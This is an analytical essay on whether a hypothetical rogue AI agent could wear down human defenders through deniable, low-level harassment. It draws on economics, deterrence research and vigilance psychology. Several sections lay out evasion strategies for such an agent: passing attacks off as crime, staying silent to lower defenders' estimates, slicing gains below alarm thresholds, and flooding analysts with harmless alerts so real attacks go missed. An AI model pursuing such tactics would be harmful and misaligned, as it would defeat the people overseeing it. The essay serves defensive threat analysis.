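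Some philosophers would value survival much more highly by counting everyone who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley call this a longtermist argument and object that it "overshoots" as a guide for governments. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice today could be worth a tiny reduction in risk. A government that followed this reasoning might build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy, because most citizens care about future generations only to a limited extent.

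People can think extinction worse than the deaths it would involve without giving it unlimited weight. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better. These answers suggest that part of the value people place on survival depends on whether they are thinking about the distant future, whereas the survival argument treats that value as fixed and enormous.

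### What funders spend now

Actual spending on AI safety is far below Jones's figures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders, and its estimates total about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds. The list leaves out most government spending and what AI companies spend on making their own models safe.

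Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that optimal spending would be at least 1 per cent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year. The expected charitable total for 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, roughly 500 times what the listed funders gave to safety that year. Adding the missing company and government spending would narrow these gaps, but that spending would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to close them.

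Shulman and Thornley find a much smaller gap. Their package allows up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year, and charitable funders may already be giving that much. The estimates differ largely because Shulman and Thornley cost a programme of research and policy work, whereas Jones asks how much would be worth spending if money kept lowering the risk at the assumed rate. A standing defence against an agent already at large would need far more than research grants, so Jones's figures may be the better guide to its rough cost.

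Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that worldwide spending on reducing existential risk from AI was $10 million to $50 million in 2020. Low spending alone doesn't show that people place little value on survival, and spending is rising. But much of the increase comes from a few wealthy donors. Their willingness to pay is weak evidence of whether voters would accept a tax for the same purpose, and a defence that relied on these donors could shrink if one or two changed their minds.

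### Paying to avert several catastrophes

Defenders would also have to pay for protection against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when protections are expensive, judging each one separately and buying all that are worth more than they cost can be a mistake. Paying for one leaves people poorer, which makes the next sacrifice more painful.

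Their simplest example has two disasters, each of which will halve consumption at some future date unless people prevent it. Preventing either one takes 35 per cent of consumption both now and later. Welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), so a loss hurts more when people have less, and a number closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
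|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing either disaster alone is worth 40 per cent of consumption and costs 35 per cent, so each passes the usual cost-benefit test. But people do best by preventing only one, because preventing both is worth 60 per cent of consumption, not 80. Once people have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of their remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

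Averting the worst disaster first is not always best. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with three disasters, people who can avert only one do best to avert the worst, but if they can avert more, they do best to avert the two lesser ones and leave the worst. Martin and Pindyck also try rough figures for seven real dangers, from a deadly virus to earthquakes. Each is worth averting by itself, but with moderate aversion to loss it is best to avert only five, leaving out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, it is best to avert the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. AI is not among the seven, and Martin and Pindyck stress that the numbers are speculative.

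Many small disasters can crowd out protection against a large one, and this is the result most relevant to harassment. Suppose there are a great many small disasters, and preventing each is worth 1 per cent of consumption and costs half a per cent. If people are strongly averse to loss, Martin and Pindyck's formula implies that a large disaster costing 5 per cent to prevent is worth preventing only if the benefit is more than about 8.7 per cent. Without the small disasters, any benefit above 5 per cent would be enough. Defenders who sensibly paid to prevent every fraud and power cut might therefore have good reason to spend less on preparing for the attack that could destroy them.

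This assumes that each disaster needs its own protection. Martin and Pindyck treat dangers that one policy can avert as a single danger with a single cost, and harassment by one agent could be like that. Finding and deleting its copies would stop the frauds and prevent the final attack. So crowding out should be worse for defenders who spend their money repairing the damage from each incident than for those who look for the agent responsible.

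Extinction also differs from the disasters in these examples, which leave everyone alive but poorer. If there are two independent extinction risks of 50 per cent each, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent. Removing the other then raises it to 100 per cent, twice the gain. Removing one threat therefore makes removing the next more worthwhile, although the effect is tiny when each risk is about 1 per cent. The budget problem still remains, because people who have already given up a third of their income will find it harder to give up more.

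### Free-riding among defenders

Jones's representative person pays the whole cost of protection and gets the whole benefit. Real defenders are many states, companies and individuals, and each can free-ride by benefiting from protection that others pay for.

Suppose ten countries can pay for a shared defence, and each $1 billion spent on it is worth $0.3 billion to each of them. If all ten contribute $1 billion each, every country gets $3 billion of protection and is $2 billion better off. But whatever the others do, a country that withholds its contribution saves $1 billion and loses only $0.3 billion of protection, so if each country follows its own interest, none of them pays.

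Existential stakes can overcome free-riding when a country's own share of the benefit exceeds the full cost. If all ten countries valued protection twice as highly, each $1 billion would be worth $0.6 billion to the country that spent it, and they would still pay nothing. If they valued protection four times as highly, each $1 billion would be worth $1.2 billion to that country, and each would pay even if the others did not. A country's share is most likely to exceed the cost when the country is large and the measure is cheap and effective.

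Shulman and Thornley's package seems to be such a case, since it would cost the United States $400 billion and bring Americans $646 billion of benefit. A country might still wait for others to pay. If Americans expected Europe to buy the same protection for everyone, they would gain $646 billion by leaving it to Europe and only $246 billion by buying it themselves. Europeans could reason the same way, and both might delay while the danger continued. Agreements to share costs can help, and could also make the $1 trillion measure worth buying. If two groups of countries each valued it at $646 billion and paid half, each would gain $146 billion.

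The problem also occurs within countries. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have an interest in working for one, because those who do the work bear much of the burden and get only a small part of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain from preventing a catastrophe that voters never knew was close. A cloud company that searches its servers for copies of a rogue agent pays for the search and annoys its customers, but most of the people it protects are not its customers.

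Jones sees a similar problem among AI companies, which he describes as a prisoner's dilemma, where choices that are rational for each party leave all of them worse off. A company may think that slowing down would achieve little because its rivals would carry on, and that it might at least be more careful than they are. One of his suggestions is to tax the specialised chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Every company would then have to contribute, so none could gain an advantage by leaving the expense to its rivals.

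Free-riding is easy to mistake for fatigue. A government that cuts its share of a joint defence may be tired of paying or may have relaxed after a crisis, but it may also still fear the agent and hope that its allies will make up the difference. An agent could encourage this by stealing a little from each of many countries, so that no country lost enough to justify paying for the search by itself.

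## How ambiguous harassment hides what is at stake

Defenders can agree that extinction would be the worst possible loss without believing that anything is about to cause it. The survival argument depends on their believing both, because its third premise is that they know what they stand to lose. If a long run of alarming incidents turns out to be burglary and bad software, they will think the danger is less likely and see less at stake.

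Once the estimate is low enough, the best level of spending in Jones's model is zero. An agent that could lower people's estimates that far would not need to tire them out.

### Mistaking an attack for something else

For more than a year, the computer worm Stuxnet made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's nuclear plant in Natanz. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm because it had infected computers all over the world. Iran cared a great deal about its nuclear programme, but that didn't help it respond to the attack while it didn't know that anyone was attacking it.

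Baliga and colleagues count this as a failure of detection, distinct from blaming the wrong attacker or raising a false alarm. In 1998, intruders took sensitive data from American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators wrongly suspected Iraq, and a strike team went to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a false alarm in 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers were apparently trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

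Whom defenders blame also depends on who else is active. Suppose criminals carry out 90 untraceable attacks a month and a rogue agent carries out 10. Defenders who knew these rates would see a 10 per cent chance that the agent was behind any one attack. If the criminals increase their attacks to 190, the chance falls to 5 per cent, although the agent is doing as much harm as before. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers who attract less suspicion face less retaliation and so become bolder. Russian military intelligence seems to have understood this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

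A rogue agent would be even harder to identify at first, because many people would not think to suspect it. Anyone who gives its existence a probability of zero will never blame it, whatever the evidence.

### Slices too thin to fight over

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains how an opponent can turn such doubts into steady gains. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have forbidden him to go in the water. The child dangles his feet from the bank, then stands up, then starts to wade, and soon his parents are shouting at him to stay where they can see him. Schelling calls this "salami tactics", a phrase that goes back at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s of having cut his rivals away slice by slice.

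The tactic works because every commitment has a threshold below which nobody acts on it, and the threshold is usually unclear. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have strayed over its border. An opponent can therefore try something small and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, it can try something slightly larger. Schelling compares this to a landlord who wants his tenants out. Throwing them into the street might start a fight, so he turns off the water and electricity and waits.

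*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article by Richard Maass, defines the method more exactly as a series of limited changes that an attacker makes without its rival's consent, each too small to provoke major retaliation. The rival has to accept each change, or slice, or take losses to reverse it. In Maass's model, the rival retaliates only if that would save it more, now and in future, than it would lose by retaliating. Suppose that each slice is worth 1 unit, that the rival would lose 5 units by retaliating, and that the attacker may or may not be planning to take ten more slices. If retaliation would save the first slice and prevent the rest, it is worthwhile only when the rival thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the others are coming, so the attacker's main task is to keep that estimate low.

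Maass lists five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: the rival has little fear of further losses, retaliating would hurt the rival, each change is hard to reverse, each slice takes little effort, and there is more to gain later. Most of these would hold for a rogue agent. It could copy itself easily, and defenders might have to shut down networks they need in order to remove it. It is less clear that its changes would be hard to reverse, because defenders can restore a damaged system from backups but cannot get back a secret once the agent has copied it.

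Harassment is a salami tactic in this sense only if its gains add up, as stolen money and computing power do. Closing a water plant for a day leaves the agent no stronger. Maass also expects attackers to choose targets that matter little to their rivals, since a threat to a rival's existence makes retaliation much more likely. This gives the survival argument some support, because nobody would knowingly let an opponent destroy them gradually. But the agent's thefts, such as a few million dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange, would look peripheral even if they were steps towards extinction.

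### How people respond to deniable attacks

Research on the "grey zone", hostile activity below the level of open war, is mixed on whether deniability protects an attacker. For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia. The casualties were always four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The scenarios varied the attacker (the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor) and whether the attack was armed or cyber.

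Cadets were more likely to want to escalate when the attack was more deniable, but they chose milder retaliation. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this by picturing conflict as a ladder. Deniable attacks are on the low rungs, where moving up one rung has little downside, so people do it readily but still end up near the bottom. An agent that relied on deniability might therefore provoke many small responses instead of none.

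The cadets also disagreed about whom to blame. Of the 245 who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 104 thought that no state supported them. Another 44 suspected Iran, 29 suspected China and 20 suspected Russia. They disagreed even though they knew that an attack had taken place and had only one to consider. Defenders facing weekly incidents would often not know whether there had been an attack. Cadets are also more hawkish than civilians.

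Ambiguity also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, find that people are less willing to give in to an attacker's demands when nobody has claimed the attack. Denial may also achieve little when the evidence is clear. *Denying the Obvious*, a research note from 2024, cites an experiment by Pischedda and Cheon in which how far people wanted to escalate did not differ significantly between an easily traceable attacker who denied responsibility and one who admitted it. An agent would therefore need to keep people truly unsure what caused an incident, which is easier with a frozen payment system than with an explosion.

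### What quiet months prove

Defenders' estimates can fall when incidents look like crime, and also when there are no incidents. Suppose investigators have connected several odd events and think there is a 20 per cent chance that a patient rogue agent is behind them. Then the events stop. If there is no agent, every later month will be quiet, meaning that nothing new points to one. If there is an agent, the investigators think it has a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet in any given month.

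After two quiet years, they can update their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. An agent would stay quiet for 24 months in a row with probability 0.9<sup>24</sup>, or about 0.08. The probability that there is an agent and that it has stayed quiet is 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016. The probability that there is no agent is 0.8, and in that case quiet is certain. The new probability that there is an agent is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.8), or about 2 per cent.

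This depends heavily on how patient they expect an agent to be.

| Expected chance that an agent stays quiet in a month | Estimate after 24 quiet months |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 6.8% |
| 0.99 | 16.4% |
| 1.00 | 20.0% |

If defenders think that an agent would stay quiet anyway, the quiet doesn't change their estimate. Two officials could start with the same estimate of 20 per cent, observe the same two years, and end up with estimates that differ tenfold, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

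Real defenders would probably be unsure which kind of agent they faced. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance of an impatient agent, which has a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet each month, and a 10 per cent chance of a patient one, which always stays quiet. After 24 quiet months, their estimate that either agent exists falls from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the impatient agent accounts for less than 1 percentage point of that. If there is an agent, it is now very likely to be the patient kind.

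The same calculation applies to incidents that defenders investigate and explain. Suppose that a rogue agent, if one exists, causes 5 per cent of suspicious incidents, and that investigators believe they would recognise half of those. Even if the agent exists, each investigation then has a 97.5 per cent chance of ending with an ordinary explanation, and 100 such results in a row would lower the estimated probability that it exists from 20 to about 2 per cent. But if investigators would really recognise only one in fifty of the agent's attacks, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent, and they would have lost nearly all their concern because they overrated their ability to detect the agent.

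### When it is reasonable to relax

Defenders can reasonably become less vigilant when they have good grounds to think they would have seen signs of a rogue AI. A thorough search of computers that finds nothing is much better evidence than an absence of complaints. A long silence is also more informative if the AI needed money, because it would have had a motive to act. Defenders who ignored such evidence would waste resources that could protect people from pandemics or nuclear war.

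Any cut in protection should still be in proportion to the fall in estimated risk. Suppose that an agent, if it exists, has a one in ten chance of eventually killing everyone. If defenders lower their estimate of the chance that it exists from 20 to 2 per cent, each person's risk of death from it falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent. At $10 million for a statistical life, the value of removing that risk falls from $200,000 to $20,000 a person. That would justify spending much less on protection, but defenders would need a further reason to stop spending altogether, such as finding that the available measures do too little to be worth their cost.

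Defenders can mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Under the original assumptions, one quiet year should lower the estimate from 20 to 6.6 per cent. If a security agency makes that change in its annual report, and the finance ministry then lowers the figure again because of the same quiet year, the ministry will arrive at 2 per cent, which only two quiet years would justify.

They can also forget that protection may be the reason for the quiet. If an agent would stay hidden while defenders watch the networks it would use, defenders should expect a quiet month whether or not it exists. The quiet is no evidence of what the agent would do once they stopped watching.

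But if defenders assume the agent is endlessly patient, no amount of quiet can lower their estimate. It then rests entirely on the original 20 per cent, and a sceptic can fairly ask where that figure came from. The same reasoning could justify permanent spending on almost any imagined enemy. Defenders would do better to look for evidence that even a silent agent would have trouble hiding, such as computing power that nobody can account for. If repeated searches found nothing, the estimate should fall, however patient the agent might be.

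### What makes a warning shot effective

Many people hope that a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that could alert people to a much larger danger, would correct any tendency to relax too far. Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence have suggested eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. It must be likely, and it must come while there is still time to act. It must be visceral enough to make an impression and sudden enough to give people a shared moment of alarm. People must not have expected it, and they must attribute it to AI. It must turn them against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

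Low-level harassment lacks suddenness almost by definition. If damage increases by a few per cent a year, no particular week stands out, and people compare each incident with the previous month rather than with ten years earlier. Impact on daily life also seems to matter more than technical seriousness. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and the shutdown that followed led to panic buying and involved the White House. A 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically more impressive, but power returned within hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

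The need for surprise follows from Bayes' rule. An event changes people's minds only if it was more likely under one explanation than another. People who have heard for years that cyberattacks will get worse can fit another attack into what they already believe, whether or not they think a rogue agent exists.

Attribution may be the hardest condition to meet, and harassment that passes for crime does not meet it at all. Even enormous harm does not guarantee attribution, since scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that even the possibility of a laboratory leak might have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, but as of August 2025 that research was continuing in most of the world with few restrictions. It also predicts that repeated small warnings about AI will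 become old news, so an escape attempt slightly more competent than the last would get little attention.

People may not need a disaster to take a rogue AI seriously, because they can understand a danger before it hurts them. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. Leaders may also take a rogue AI more seriously than an industrial accident that would kill other people, because a rogue AI could kill them along with everyone else. But the American government first used its understanding of nuclear weapons to build the bomb. Physicists could also calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion in advance, whereas experts disagree about how likely a rogue AI is.

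Another reply is that preparation matters more than the event itself. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that some American officials had already wanted to do this and took their opportunity. This grim precedent suggests that a fairly small AI incident could lead to a large response if enough people had decided beforehand what such an incident would mean. They would have to expect that kind of event in general and still be surprised when it happened.

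The eight conditions are also stricter than defenders need. They describe what might stop the development of more powerful AI, so an event that only persuades people to buy better security does not meet them. Defenders who already face an agent and want to maintain their protection would still consider that event a success. A series of unremarkable frauds is unlikely to produce an international treaty, but it could be enough to persuade an organisation to renew its security budget for another year.

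People can learn a great deal from small events when investigators can establish the cause. American aviation regulators study every crash and have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts these regulators with AI companies, which cannot yet trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause as an engineer can trace a crash to a broken part. The section "How people and institutions responded to repeated AI incidents" covers reactions to the AI incidents of 2026.

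### The agent's choice between harassment and silence

An agent that tries to make defenders relax risks exposing itself by harassing them, because every attack leaves evidence, such as a piece of code or the route that the money took. Suppose it attacks once a week for two years, and each attack has a 1 per cent chance of leaving clear proof that an agent exists. The chance that at least one of the 104 attacks leaves such proof is about 65 per cent. If the agent takes more care and cuts the chance per attack to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance is about 10 per cent over two years and 41 per cent over ten.

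Harassment also improves defences. If an agent uses a weakness to steal a little money, defenders can find and repair that weakness, which the agent may have needed later for something more important. A campaign against thousands of targets has thousands of potential investigators, and only one of them has to notice the pattern.

The agent cannot be sure where the alarm threshold is, either. Schelling says salami tactics sometimes fail for this reason. The Soviet Union increased its military presence in Cuba bit by bit until the United States reacted, and the Korean War may have begun as a probe meant to stay below the American threshold. He suggests that a country which occasionally reacts when it doesn't need to will be harder to test. If defenders fully investigated one incident in twenty, chosen at random, they would investigate about five of the agent's 104 attacks, however trivial they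 looked.

An agent might try to avoid this by keeping its attacks at a level that defenders have already tolerated. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, a preliminary draft by Gieczewski (2023), gives a reason to doubt that the attacks would stay at that level. In its model, one side makes a demand in each period, and the other accepts it or breaks off relations for good. Earlier work by the economist Jean Tirole found that if the second side's limit is fixed, the best demand stays the same throughout. Gieczewski lets the limit change slightly without the demanding side seeing it, and the demands may then creep upwards until the other side inevitably breaks off relations.

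This happens because a slight increase looks almost free of risk. It causes a break only if the defenders are already close to their limit and are also having a bad month. If each has a 1 per cent chance and they are independent, the risk is 1 in 10,000, while the extra gain is nearly certain. The agent takes the gain and faces the same temptation in the next period. When both sides look ahead, the result holds only under further conditions, which are easier to meet if the side making demands is the more patient one, as an agent without an electorate might be. However, the other side in the model can always see what it is losing, while defenders against a hidden agent often could not. An agent that valued secrecy more than stolen money might also stop.

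A silent agent avoids most of these difficulties. It leaves far less evidence and doesn't prompt defenders to repair weaknesses. If defenders expect an agent to be active, two quiet years can lower their estimate of the probability that one exists from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. But a silent agent gives up the money and computing power it could have stolen, and routine searches may still find it. Silence also doesn't lower the estimate of defenders who expect a patient agent to be silent.

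An agent that already had what it needed would therefore often do better to wait than to harass. Harassment makes more sense for an agent that needs income, or that wants suspicious events to become so common that preparations for a large attack go unnoticed. An agent might also hope to make defenders distrust their own warnings through the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. Even if the survival argument is correct and harassment usually fails, defenders could still lose to an agent that had never harassed them.

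### Why small losses cannot bankrupt the defenders

If an agent chooses harassment, then as long as the damage stays below the alarm threshold, it will be small compared with economic growth. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027 after inflation, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*. If harassment destroyed 0.5 per cent of output every year, growth at the 2026 rate would make up for each year's loss in about two months.

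The loss would be more serious if the attacks took half a percentage point off growth itself by damaging factories and power stations or discouraging investment. The table starts with output at 100 and assumes that growth would stay at 3.1 per cent without the attacks.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No harassment | 136 | 184 |
| 0.5% of each year's output destroyed | 135 | 183 |
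| Growth lowered by 0.5 points a year | 129 | 167 |

Even in the worst of these cases, the world is two-thirds richer after 20 years than when the harassment began, so it could afford more protection.

World averages can hide severe hardship. If the whole 0.5 per cent fell on a country that produced 2 per cent of world output, that country would lose a quarter of its income. Nordqvist also reports the IMF's warning that high energy prices, concentrated investment in AI and rising debt costs have left countries less able to absorb another shock. But an agent that ruined a country would cross the alarm threshold and lose the ambiguity that protected it. Damage small enough to pass for crime or malfunction can defeat the defenders only by wearing down their will to keep defending.

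## Fatigue in the people who watch, warn and decide

A society's will to defend itself depends partly on individuals doing small jobs well, such as a bank clerk turning down a strange login request, an analyst reading an alert to the end, or a duty officer deciding whether to wake a minister. Psychologists have studied how people in such jobs stop responding properly, but mostly over minutes or hours, whereas an exhaustion strategy would take years. The findings matter most where the decline persists after a night's sleep or a change of shift.

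### Weariness among computer users

In early 2011, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 40 people from around Washington and central Pennsylvania about online shopping, banking and security. They did not ask about tiredness, but more than half mentioned it. The researchers published the results in 2016. NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes people who had once needed one password at work and now had 25 or 30. Many felt resigned, and they tended to avoid decisions, take the easiest option or ignore the rules.

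Some of what participants said had little to do with fatigue. Many doubted that anyone would want their information and knew nobody who had been hacked, so they saw little at stake. Others left security to their bank or to someone with more experience, which resembles free-riding. Some asked how they could protect themselves when large organisations kept falling victim to attacks. If their own efforts made no difference, ignoring the advice was sensible. The researchers concluded that fatigue affects how people weigh the benefits of security against its drawbacks, and strengthens their belief that following advice does little good.

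The interviews are weak evidence about national defence. CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber ‘security fatigue’* points out that the participants were not a representative sample, and that the researchers analysed their language instead of counting answers. The researchers spoke to each person at only one point in time, so the results can't show that anyone had become wearier over the years. The interviewees were also protecting their own accounts, without the training, shifts and supervisors that professional defenders have. NIST planned to interview security professionals next. The interviews are still relevant because an agent could enter a well-defended organisation through one ordinary employee's account, and that employee may well feel as the interviewees did.

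### Losing attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators got worse at spotting submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended that nobody do such work for longer than that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

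Mackworth also looked for remedies. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline in observers' vigilance. Urging the observers to pay special attention had no effect. This suggests that speeches about survival may not keep a tired watcher alert, although an experimenter's request is very different from a real danger.

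An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities:

*sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*caution = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The hit rate is the share of real signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events she reports. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The table shows an imaginary analyst at the start of a watch and two ways she might change.

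| | Attacks reported | Harmless events reported | Sensitivity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More reluctant to report | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

A supervisor could help the reluctant analyst by asking her to escalate doubtful cases. That would not help an analyst who can no longer tell an attack from a software fault, because she would escalate more faults as well as more attacks.

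Researchers still disagree about which change is more common. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues that combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a fairly large average fall in sensitivity, with an effect size of 0.71. But observers in these experiments often make almost no false alarms from the start. If they become more reluctant to report, their hit rate can fall while their false-alarm rate hardly can, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that may not have happened.

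Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, they added the names of other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. They analysed only the responses to the targets and these added names, and found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate think we shouldn't conclude from this that sensitivity never falls. They also point to evidence that people sometimes stop attending altogether for short periods, which can look like either greater caution or lower sensitivity.

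Evidence from real jobs is less worrying. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists examining breast X-rays of more than a million women in England. The specialists found cancers just as well after 200 cases without a break as they had at the start. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7 per cent to 3.2 per cent. Most of the women called back did not have cancer, so calling back fewer made the screening more accurate overall.

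Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of how performance declines during real work. In one, radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a study of 16 air-traffic radar operators found no decline. Airport screeners who could work up to an hour did as well as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norway, breast specialists detected about 5 per cent fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19 per cent. The English specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, which a guard watching a live network may not be able to do.

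The decline in vigilance that Mackworth found gives a rogue AI only a limited opportunity. It might strike at the end of a long shift, but a rested colleague soon takes over, and the decline need not build up from shift to shift, even over ten years. Rotating staff does not, however, change how rare real attacks are.

### Why people miss rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when they appeared in half of the images, and 30 per cent when they appeared in only one in a hundred, as reported by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Even rarer targets can be harder still to catch. In a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, they spotted 92 per cent of those that turned up more than 1 per cent of the time,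 but only 27 per cent of those that turned up less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested breast-cancer specialists on the same cases in two settings. The specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancer was common. They had the same skill and the same professional reasons to care in both settings.

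*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had seen one, with an effect size of 1.8. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed about as large a shift as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report more extreme results, and fewer than half of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues wanted to include had usable data.

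People who expect to find nothing want more evidence before they report a target, and they also give up each search sooner. Their minds may also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If that holds outside the experiment, rare attacks are dangerous partly because looking for them is boring. But the participants were online volunteers searching for coloured letters, and they reported their own lapses.

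An agent might do better to set off thousands of harmless alerts than to carry out more attacks. If analysts recognise its attacks, attacks no longer seem rare, and the analysts will probably search more carefully. Harmless alerts have the opposite effect because they make attacks a smaller share of the total. Ten attacks among twenty alerts are half of the total, and at Wolfe's miss rates analysts would miss fewer than one on average. Ten among a thousand are only 1 per cent, and analysts would miss about three.

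Investigating the alerts could make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each search whether they had been right. They mostly learned that there had been nothing to find. An analyst who hears that yet another case was a broken printer gets similar feedback. In some simpler tasks without such feedback, people instead begin to count milder cases as belonging to a category when clear examples become rarer. Defenders who seldom learn how their cases end might therefore become too quick to see threats, which would waste money but make them harder to catch off guard.

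### Warnings that turn out to be false

The people who receive warnings have to decide whether to act, after someone else has already decided that there may be danger. The false-alarm effect could make them slower to act.

Laboratory studies have found such an effect. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz describes experiments in which people threatened with an electric shock showed less fear at a second threat after the experimenter had called off the first. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a forecasting aid. Very high false-alarm rates led to poorer decisions, but so did very low ones, since an aid that rarely gives a false alarm may also miss real frosts. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change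 whether people followed the advice.

Field studies of weather warnings disagree more sharply. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of false alarms. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected. This suggests that people had learned to ignore the warnings, although the study measured casualties and could not observe who took shelter.

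But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents had a poor idea of that rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Dow and Cutter (1998) asked people in the Carolinas about two hurricanes that had threatened the coast in the same summer. Evacuating unnecessarily for the first had little influence on whether they evacuated for the second.

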